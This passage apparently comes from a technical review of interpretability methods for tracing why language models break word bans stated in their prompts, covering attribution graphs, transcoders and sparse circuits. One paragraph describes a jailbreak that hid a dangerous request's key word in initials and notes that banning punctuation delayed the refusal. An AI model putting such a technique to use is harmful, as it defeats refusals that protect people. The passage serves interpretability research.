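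By this calculation, "say Paris" has 2.7 / 6.2 = 44 percent of the influence on the output, "avoid this word" has 48 percent and the error has 8 percent. "France" supplies two thirds of the input to "say Paris", so its influence is 29 percent. The banned "Paris" has 63 percent, but the calculation ignores signs, so this figure doesn't show that the banned word mostly works against the answer.

The error term has little influence, but without it the difference would be −0.3 and the model would answer "Lyon". Someone who looked only at the labelled features would wrongly predict that the model obeys the rule. This mistake is a particular risk when a violation is nearly a tie, because pruning also removes small contributions first.

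The graph also predicts that doubling the activation of the banned "Paris" would raise "say Paris" and "avoid this word" to 4.0 each, changing the output to 3.6 − 6.0 + 0.5 = −1.9. If "Paris" still leads after the same change in the original model, the graph is missing something important.

### Building a graph for an open model

The circuit-tracer library, by Hanna and colleagues, automates most of this. The researcher loads a model with its transcoders, passes in a prompt and gets back the matrix of edges. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95 percent of the probability. For a ban, tracing the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" works better, because "Paris" may not be among the most likely tokens when the model complies. The library then prunes the graph and opens it in a viewer, where the researcher can inspect, label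 and group the features.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, runs the same steps in a browser from a typed prompt, so users don't need to write code or have their own graphics card. It supports Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The Gemma model is a base model, so Qwen3 is probably better for studying a prohibition. The prompt should use Qwen3's chat format with intermediate reasoning turned off, so that the answer is the next token. For other models, the researcher may need to train new transcoders, which *CLT-Forge* (2026) is designed to make easier.

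To change a feature, the researcher specifies its layer, token position, number and new activation. Hanna's team used this to check a graph for Gemma 2, which suggested that the model identified Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their activation on a similar prompt about Oakland. The top answer changed from "Austin", at 44 percent, to "Sacramento", at 30 percent. Because these interventions were large, the result is stronger evidence that the Texas features contribute to the answer than that any edge in the graph has exactly the right size.

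### Comparing a violation with a compliant answer

A graph of one violation can't show which of its parts are unusual. Suppose the model answers "Paris" when the rule forbids it but obeys a ban on "Rome" when asked about Italy. Here are some invented edges into the output for both prompts, where the output compares the forbidden city with a permitted one.

| Source | France (violation) | Italy (compliance) |
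|---|---|---|
| "Say" the banned city | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| "Avoid this word" | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| Error | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +0.2 | −1.0 |

The model favours the forbidden answer equally on both prompts but suppresses it less for France. One step back in the graph, the researcher might find that the banned word's feature has an activation of 2.0 on both prompts, but that its effective weight on "avoid this word" is 1.0 for France and 1.4 for Italy. That would mean the model registers both bans equally well but passes less of that information to "avoid this word" for France. Raising "avoid this word" from 2.0 to 2.8 on the France prompt should then produce "Lyon".

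The researcher has to match features by their role, since "say Paris" and "say Rome" are different features. The comparison should also include features that are active on only one of the prompts. Because a single pair is weak evidence, the pattern would have to hold across many pairs with similar baseline probabilities.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that answer from documents in the prompt. Correct answers tended to have deeper and more connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the documents had fragmented ones. The study also trains a classifier to predict faithfulness from the graph's shape. But the shape may predict faithfulness without causing it, because easier questions might produce both better answers and more connected graphs.

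The target of a graph can be the output of a linear probe instead of a word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to trace a probe's output back to the features that produce it. With a probe for "this prompt forbids Paris", such a graph could show whether the probe depends on a feature for the banned city or only on one for the word "not".

### The closest published examples

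Very few published attribution graphs show a model breaking a rule stated in its prompt. Studies of conflicting instructions, such as Zeng's work on Llama-3.1-8B, have mostly used probes, logit attribution and steering.

One graph in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) does trace an instruction from the prompt to the answer, but in this case the model follows the instruction. When told "You are a preschool student", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "I don't know" to a question about the square root of 27. Without the instruction, it answers correctly. In the graph, features for preschool lead to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, which promote "I don't know". A feature for hard problems adds to the effect. That feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers even when told it is a preschooler. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

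*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the fullest example of a restraint that fails. The restraint comes from training, not the prompt. Developers train the model to reply that it doesn't know when it lacks the information, and it usually does. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of such a person.

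The graph for that apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any user-assistant conversation switch this group on, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced answers that suggested uncertainty.

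The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, left the "known answer" features inactive, and the model said it couldn't name a paper.

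Lindsey and colleagues conclude that these tests uncovered only part of the explanation. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations.

If a ban on "Paris" worked similarly, the model would break it because something switched off the "avoid this word" features. An ordinary graph could easily miss this because it includes only active features. The researchers found the suppressed features in Haiku by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, then traced what was suppressing them. For a ban, the features to look for would be those active on the compliant prompt.

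### Missing attention, and how to trace it

Lindsey's group estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, so we can learn little from them about how often the method would explain a typical violation.

A common reason attribution graphs fail is that they treat attention as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

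This omission can be more serious when a restraint fails. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the key word of a dangerous request in the initials of other words, which got Haiku to begin answering. The model began to refuse in its second sentence, which opened with "However". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promoted that word. Switching them off while holding attention fixed made the model refuse directly, without "However". When the researchers let attention change as well, the model kept complying. The refusal evidently depended mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. The researchers still used the finding to predict correctly that telling the model not to use punctuation would delay the refusal.

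Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two tokens. If features describe both streams, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Feature i is at the query token, which attends to other tokens, feature j is at the key token, which might receive attention, and v is a feature's direction. The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. These terms are called query-key attributions.

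For "Aunt Sally", Kamath's group showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The group then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of the important heads, which made up about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common aunt names instead.

The same method could help explain why some suppressing heads in Llama-2-7b-chat attend more strongly to a forbidden word when it is the correct answer, a question Wang's group left open. If the largest term pairs "say Paris" with a feature for a banned "Paris", the head's attention depends on the ban. If it pairs "say Paris" with a feature for any mention of "Paris", the head may just suppress repetition, as L10H7 does.

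To find which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

loading = a_s a_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) × attention from t's token to s's token

where V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. This works only if an edge passes through a single layer of heads, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially over longer distances. The researchers therefore used feature dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer in place of transcoders. The drawback is that effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for very small changes.

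Query-key attributions also explain a head's scores but not the softmax step, which turns those scores into attention by weighing tokens against each other. A head may attend only weakly to the banned word because another token scored higher, and the researcher still has to check for that by hand. Hanna's team listed attribution to attention patterns as a possible addition to circuit-tracer, so users may need to write their own code for it.

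### Error terms that hide the path

An error term has no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could see that refusal features were active but not what had activated them. Error terms are more likely to block a path when the text is unusual, because transcoders learn mostly from ordinary text.

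Plain negation can cause the same problem, so even a simply worded prohibition may not produce a readable graph. When Zhou and colleagues used feature dictionaries to examine feed-forward layers that mattered for "not", the reconstruction error sometimes received all of the attribution.

Researchers measure the problem with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features rather than starting in error terms. In one example from Ameisen's group, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the model's own neurons on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 units active at each token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another common type, with a fixed number of active features, did not.

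### Does the substitute work like the original?

A graph can have a high replacement score and still describe the wrong mechanism. The simplest check is to run the substitute without the error terms and see whether it gives the same answers as the original. For the 18-layer model, the best cross-layer transcoder matched the original's most likely next token in 50 percent of cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompts explain at least some of this gap, since Ameisen's group left out every case where the original model was more than 80 percent confident.

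Matching the model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily give a better graph, either. In a review of the method by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team trained GPT-2 transcoders further to improve this match. The distance between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A more direct test makes the same change in both models. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A short path near the output is therefore more trustworthy than a long one that begins at the rule.

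*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can produce the right output using a different computation from the original. The original computation takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one particular list appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised the whole list and produced its answer, although the original has no such shortcut. Similarly, if a prohibition such as "Do not say" appears often enough in similar sentences, a transcoder might learn a feature for the whole pattern even though the model combines its parts. Olah removed the shortcut by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, but tested this only in the toy model.

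Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model computes, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The study used a hand-built two-layer network that checks whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

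The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes activating another feature in a later layer more than letting an active feature write to one more layer. If a feature writes equally strongly to N layers, the size of its combined output vector grows only as √N.

The researchers also found signs of the problem in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model completes a list of verbs in a well-known software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for the licence, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model's prediction changed from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention also worked on a licence they had made up. This supports the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the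 researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right.

When a prompt bans a word, a cross-layer graph is most likely to miss the middle step. It might connect the tokens of "Do not say Paris" directly to the output, even if the original model first forms something like "avoid this word". Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders are both available for Gemma 2, so a researcher can build both graphs for the same prompt. If only the per-layer graph contains the middle step, the researcher can suppress that step's features in the original model. If this makes "Paris" more likely under the ban but not when the prompt permits the word, that would suggest the cross-layer graph has skipped a real step.

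## Complete circuits in models with few connections

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute may reach the same output in a different way. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model whose own weights are easy to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing almost all of a model's weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight passes nothing on, so each neuron has only a few connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary (dense) model.

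### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and typically have 8 layers and 2,048 numbers, or channels, in the residual stream at each token. Gao's group trained them on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the fraction of weights kept from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point.

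The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the next token has to be one of two options. In one task, the model has to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with "in" or a colon, depending on whether the line starts a "for" loop or a "while" loop.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask, controlled by an adjustable number τ, which determines its activation:

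activation = x if τ > 0, and x̄ otherwise

Here x is the node's normal activation and x̄ is its average over the training data. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

The constant λ sets the penalty for each extra node. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

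At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers replaced only a circuit's nodes with their average values, performance on the task became much worse, even though the circuit makes up a tiny fraction of the model.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. In code such as print("hello"), the opening parenthesis and quotation mark form a single token, as do the closing quotation mark and parenthesis. The circuit therefore selects one of two closing tokens based on which opening token came before.

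Double and single quotation marks activate different channels of the residual stream, numbered 205 and 207. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read both channels. One neuron responds to either type of mark and writes to channel 985, which shows where a string opened. The other writes to channel 460, which becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 uses both results. Its key comes from channel 985, so it attends mostly to the token that opened the string, and its value comes from channel 460, so it copies the type of mark. At the end of the string, the head writes that type to channel 83, which determines the closing token.

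Four of the nine edges lead from channels into the neurons, and two lead from the neurons back to the stream. The other three are for the head's key, value and output. No edge leads to the query because it is nearly constant. When the researchers fixed the query at one value across the training data, the model's loss rose by only 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

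The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in total, most of which play no part in the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

Another circuit, which the researchers understand less fully, is closer to what a model needs to obey a ban on a particular word. If the code contains "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" to the token "set()". When "current" appears again, a second head matches the two occurrences of the name and retrieves the type, so the model continues with ".add" instead of "+=". A model told "Do not say Paris" could similarly attach the ban to "Paris" and later match that word with the answer it is about to give.

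### How the model counts brackets

In another task, the model has to end a simple list with "]" and a list inside another list with "]]". The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" activates three channels, which an attention head in layer 2 combines into a single value. This value is high at open brackets and low elsewhere.
2. The head's query is almost zero, so it gives every token about the same attention. Its output is therefore the average of that value over the whole context. The head writes the average to channel 1249, where it serves as a measure of nesting depth.
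3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query, and the resulting scores compete with a large fixed score called an attention sink. If the depth is high enough to beat the sink, the head promotes "]]".

An average over the context depends on the length of the context as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the value is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. With k open brackets among n tokens, the average is k/n. In this simplified example with invented numbers, the second head's score is 200 × k/n and the sink's score is 14, so the share of attention that escapes the sink is

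σ(200 × k/n − 14)

| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Share escaping the sink | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 2% | "]" (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | Over 99% | "]]" (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 2% | "]" (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 25 | 0.080 | 88% | "]]" (wrong) |

The nested list of 40 tokens has the same average as the simple list of 20, so the second head cannot distinguish them. With these numbers, the model closes nested lists wrongly in prompts of 29 or more tokens.

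The real model made both kinds of error. When Gao and colleagues put an unmatched "[" in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with "]]". They also tested nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the activation of channel 1249 fell and the probability of "]]" fell with it, until "]" became more likely. The researchers call this context dilution. They found it in the complete model, so pruning did not create the error.

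The same trick worked on dense models of similar ability. This makes the result more useful, but it doesn't show that dense models also average over brackets. Extra elements also move the open brackets further from the end of the list, and that distance might itself cause errors. Putting the extra text before the list would help separate the two explanations. An average over the whole context falls by the same amount wherever the text goes, but a model that handles distant brackets badly should have trouble only when the text is inside the list.

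### Would a ban become diluted too?

The explanation of how the bracket circuit works correctly predicts when the model will fail. Most traces of broken rules don't include such an explanation. But the circuit follows Python syntax, which the model learned in training. The prompt doesn't tell the model to match its brackets, so the wrong answer doesn't break a stated rule.

Whether a ban would weaken in the same way depends on how selectively a head attends to it. If the token that carries the ban scores s points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, its share of the attention is

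w = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

When s is 0, the head averages over the context and w is 1/n, as in the bracket circuit. When s is 6, w is 96 percent with 20 tokens, 91 percent with 40 and 61 percent with 256. A long prompt therefore reduces w much less in a selective head than in one that averages.

The string circuit is also less sensitive to length because it encodes the type of mark as a positive or negative signal. Dilution shrinks the signal but doesn't change its sign. The bracket circuit compares the size of its signal with a fixed threshold, so dilution can reverse the answer. A ban resembles the bracket case because it must be strong enough to outweigh the model's preference for the forbidden word.

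### Pruning can find the wrong circuit

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is a replication with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the pruning method also found circuits for tasks the model had no reason to have learned. In one nonsense task, the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, while the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

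Another experiment showed that a circuit can work on the prompts used for pruning and fail on others. Each prompt named two people, and the correct next word was "him" or "her", whichever matched the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. The complete model was right on 81 percent of prompts where both people had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, so they must have used the shortcut.

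Drori points out that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Drori set pruned nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that setting them to their average values, as in the original study, might have given more faithful ones. The evidence for Gao's bracket circuit goes beyond its small size, because the circuit predicted errors that the complete model then made.

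### Interpreting one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, but sparse models also make it possible to examine a weight without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied and calculated

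recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_intact) / (L_removed − L_intact)

L is the model's loss in each condition. A recovery of 1 means the description covers every place where the weight matters. The researchers also restored the weight everywhere except where the description applied, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the description applied to no more than half of all tokens.

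On new text, the share of sampled nonzero weights that reliably passed was 15 percent in Gao's sparse model, 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model, 1.5 percent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The method can also show detail that is missing from a label for a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers, but its input weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit numbers and two-digit numbers.

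This method would probably miss a weight that enforces a ban. The descriptions rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none included a condition such as being inside an open string. A weight that matters only when an earlier sentence forbids a word would count as uninterpretable, even if its function were simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a description shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

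### Making existing models sparser

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a dense model that already exists. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

hW ≈ hAB = Σᵢ (h · Aᵢ) Bᵢ

Unit i reads a few channels of an activation h through column Aᵢ and writes to a few others through row Bᵢ. The method fits A and B, with a fixed number of nonzero entries, to make hAB as close as possible to hW on real activations. A researcher can then switch off each unit separately.

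The team compared this method with transcoders and another decomposition method in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. When the substitutes predicted text equally well, this method generally needed fewer edges to reproduce or disrupt a behaviour. It also used less than 1 percent as much data. Most of these tests replaced a single matrix and left the rest of the model dense, so they did not produce a complete circuit.

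Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse decompositions. The accumulated errors brought the loss to 3.90, and adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. Both versions kept about a third of their weights, so we can learn little from this comparison about models that keep 1 in 1,000.

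The method is useful for studying stated rules mainly because it should also work on models that follow instructions. For example, a researcher could decompose the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised the forbidden word's score in Rana's study, and compare each unit's contribution when the prompt bans the word with its contribution when the prompt allows it. The published tests cover tasks such as comparing numbers and choosing pronouns, but not rules in the prompt.

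Training a model further to make it sparse can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies such training to the attention in existing models. In GPT-2, the circuits before and after the training overlapped by only about 40 to 50 percent, so the sparse version is at best a partial guide to the original.

Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one to try to keep their computations more similar. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another map converts them back. Training rewards accurate predictions when the early layers run in one model and the later layers in the other.

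The bridges make it possible to find a readable channel in the sparse model and change the corresponding direction in the dense one. In a pair of four-layer models, the researchers took a channel for the type of quotation mark and applied

change in dense activation = α × (a_single − a_double) × v

Here a is the channel's activation for each type of mark, v is the direction the bridge assigns to the channel, and α sets the strength from 0 to 1. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change for lines that should end in a colon had a smaller effect. Like other steering experiments, these don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

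### What is missing for stated rules

None of Gao's sparse models would work for the Paris prompt. They continue Python code, have a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens and were not trained to follow instructions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured a loss of 2.34 on Python and 3.70 on simple English stories for one of these models.

Training a sparse model large enough to follow instructions would take a great deal of compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. In 2025, Gao's group could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 survey. The decomposition of Qwen3.5-27B works at a larger scale, but only for one matrix at a time. Training a bridged sparse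 model on a narrow range of prompts would take less compute, and Gao's group suggests doing this for behaviours such as refusal. Prompts with prohibitions would also be suitable.

Models that limit activations instead of weights are already available for ordinary English. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) released 35 five-layer models trained on children's stories. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active at a token, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. But these circuits include only feed-forward neurons and keep all the attention heads, so they would not show which heads pass information about a ban to the answer.

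### A small experiment with an explicit ban

A much simpler model could still break a rule stated in its prompt. Suppose a researcher invents a language of 50 words and 10 cues. Each cue has a default answer, which follows it 60 percent of the time for some cues and 99 percent for others. Every sequence starts with PERMIT or FORBID and a word, continues with filler, and ends with a cue and an answer. If the word after FORBID would have been the answer, the training text always uses the cue's next most common answer instead.

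The model has to learn what FORBID means, just as Gao's models learned Python. But the forbidden word changes from one sequence to the next, so the model can only get it from the prompt. PERMIT and FORBID occupy the same position, which makes activation patching easy.

If the training text always keeps the rule, the model may learn to keep it too. The researcher could induce violations by testing with more filler than the training text contained, or by making bans on the strongest defaults rare in training. Suppose the forbidden word leads by D without the ban, and a single head would lower that lead by b if it gave the ban all its attention. With the attention share w from above, the model breaks the rule when b × w is less than D, which is when

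n > 1 + e^s × (b/D − 1)

The table gives the length at which violations would begin for two heads with invented values.

| Head | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the context (s = 0, b = 100) | About 50 tokens | About 25 tokens |
| Selects the ban (s = 5, b = 6) | About 298 tokens | About 75 tokens |

Doubling the lead halves the length for the first head but cuts it to about a quarter for the second. The researcher could therefore estimate s and b from the circuit, predict where violations should begin for each cue, and test those predictions on the complete model.

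The pruning target would have to change from minimising the loss on the correct answer to preserving the complete model's logit difference, on both violations and compliant answers. Masks that minimise the loss will tend to remove whatever promotes the forbidden word, which is part of the explanation for a violation. Pruned nodes should be set to their averages over PERMIT sequences, as in mean ablation of a head. Drori's results are a good reason to repeat the pruning from many starting points and to test each circuit on new combinations of cues and bans.

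Existing models suggest that the experiment is practical. The bridged sparse model *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* has only 2 layers and was trained on 3 billion tokens of simple English stories. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026), models with about 416 million parameters, up to 90 percent of them zero, learned to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The researchers generated the proofs from fixed rules and varied the names, much as the ban experiment would vary the forbidden word.

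Sheng and Fu also found that the measured overlap between circuits can depend on how ties between equally scored attention heads are broken. A dense and a sparse model seemed to use mostly the same heads when a fixed rule broke the ties, but the overlap fell sharply when the ties were broken at random. Before concluding that violations and compliant answers use the same heads, the researcher should check that the result doesn't depend on such a choice.

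## Checking a trace and the limits of attributing a violation to components

Suppose a trace of the Paris prompt ends with the claim that four attention heads carry the ban. Five tests on the complete model show how far to trust that claim. They are best run in the order below, because the later ones take more work and are harder to pass.

1. **Sufficiency.** Run the prompt with the ban, but fix every component outside the set at its value from the permission prompt. The ban should still lower the lead of "Paris" by about as much as before.
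2. **Necessity.** Fix only the four heads at their values from the permission prompt. The lead should rise to about its level with permission.
3. **Specificity.** Repeat both experiments with random sets of heads. The effects should be much smaller.
4. **No damage elsewhere.** Change the same four heads on prompts that permit "Paris", ban another word or contain no rule. The answers should hardly change.
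5. **Prediction.** Use the explanation to name new prompts on which the model will break the rule, and only then run them.

When the model has broken the rule, the sufficiency test has to check that the circuit matches the model's logit difference, both with the ban and with the permission. Matching the answer isn't enough, because a circuit that leaves out the ban entirely also answers "Paris".

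The result of the specificity test depends on which random sets the researcher chooses. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compared published circuits with random ones of different sizes. Two of the published circuits, including one for completing a sentence with the right name, reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model. Two others beat random circuits containing 30 percent. In the necessity test, the published circuits' advantage shrank as the random circuits grew, because a large random circuit often includes the connections that matter.

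Most heads have very little effect on any one task, so a few random heads make a weak comparison. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter one for three heads in GPT-2 Small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the original three in depth, damage to the task and how much they changed the output.

Few traces reach the prediction test. The California test in Llama-2 passed it, as did the forecast of context dilution in the bracket circuit.

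### How candidate features for grammar violations fared

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) turned similar tests into criteria for rejecting a hypothesis. They asked whether six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, contain features that detect grammatical errors in the sentences they read. Although the study concerns rules of grammar rather than instructions in a prompt, the same criteria would suit features that supposedly enforce a ban.

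The sentences came in pairs that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Hardy and Padó selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood. The candidates for a phenomenon had to meet three criteria in the same layer:

- Removing them makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and does so more than removing random features.
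- Removing them changes grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, and no more than removing random features does.
- Removing them affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that met each criterion in at least one layer.

| Model | Raises ungrammatical sentences | Spares grammatical sentences | Affects ungrammatical ones more | All three |
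|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Of the four cases that met every criterion, only one, in GPT-2 Small, was also statistically significant. A researcher who checked only the first criterion would have reported a detector in 61 of 78 cases. Hardy and Padó conclude that the models' information about violations cannot be cleanly separated from their general representation of a sentence.

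However, the last criterion is stricter than its description, because the formula requires ungrammatical sentences to end up more likely than grammatical ones after the removal. For agreement between determiners and nouns in GPT-2 Small, removing the features raised the likelihood scores of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and those of grammatical ones by only 0.046. The candidates still failed because the grammatical sentences scored 0.52 higher after the removal. For words like "ever", which need a negative context, the ungrammatical sentences scored 3.8 higher even when the researchers removed random features, so half of the criterion was already met before the candidates were tested. Comparing the two changes in score directly would be fairer, but most candidates would still fail because removing them usually changed the scores of grammatical sentences too.

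### When heads share the work

Testing whether a component is necessary works poorly when another component can do the same job. Suppose "Paris" leads by 3 without the ban. In one hypothetical model, two heads each subtract 4 from that lead. In another, two heads subtract 4 only if both are working.

| Heads working | Lead if each subtracts 4 | Lead if they work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −1 |
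| One | −1 | +3 |
| Neither | +3 | +3 |

If each of two heads subtracts 4, removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, and removing both causes the violation. If neither head works without the other, removing either one causes the violation, so each gets credit for the full effect of 4 and the credits add up to 200 percent of that effect.

Any claim that a head is "40 percent responsible" therefore depends on a rule for dividing credit. Suppose heads A and B carry the same signal to a later layer, which lowers the lead by 4 if it receives the signal from either head or both. Head C independently lowers the lead by another 2. The total effect is 6, and three reasonable rules divide it differently.

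| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the complete model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Effect of the head when it works alone | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Average effect of adding the head, over all possible orders | 33% | 33% | 33% |

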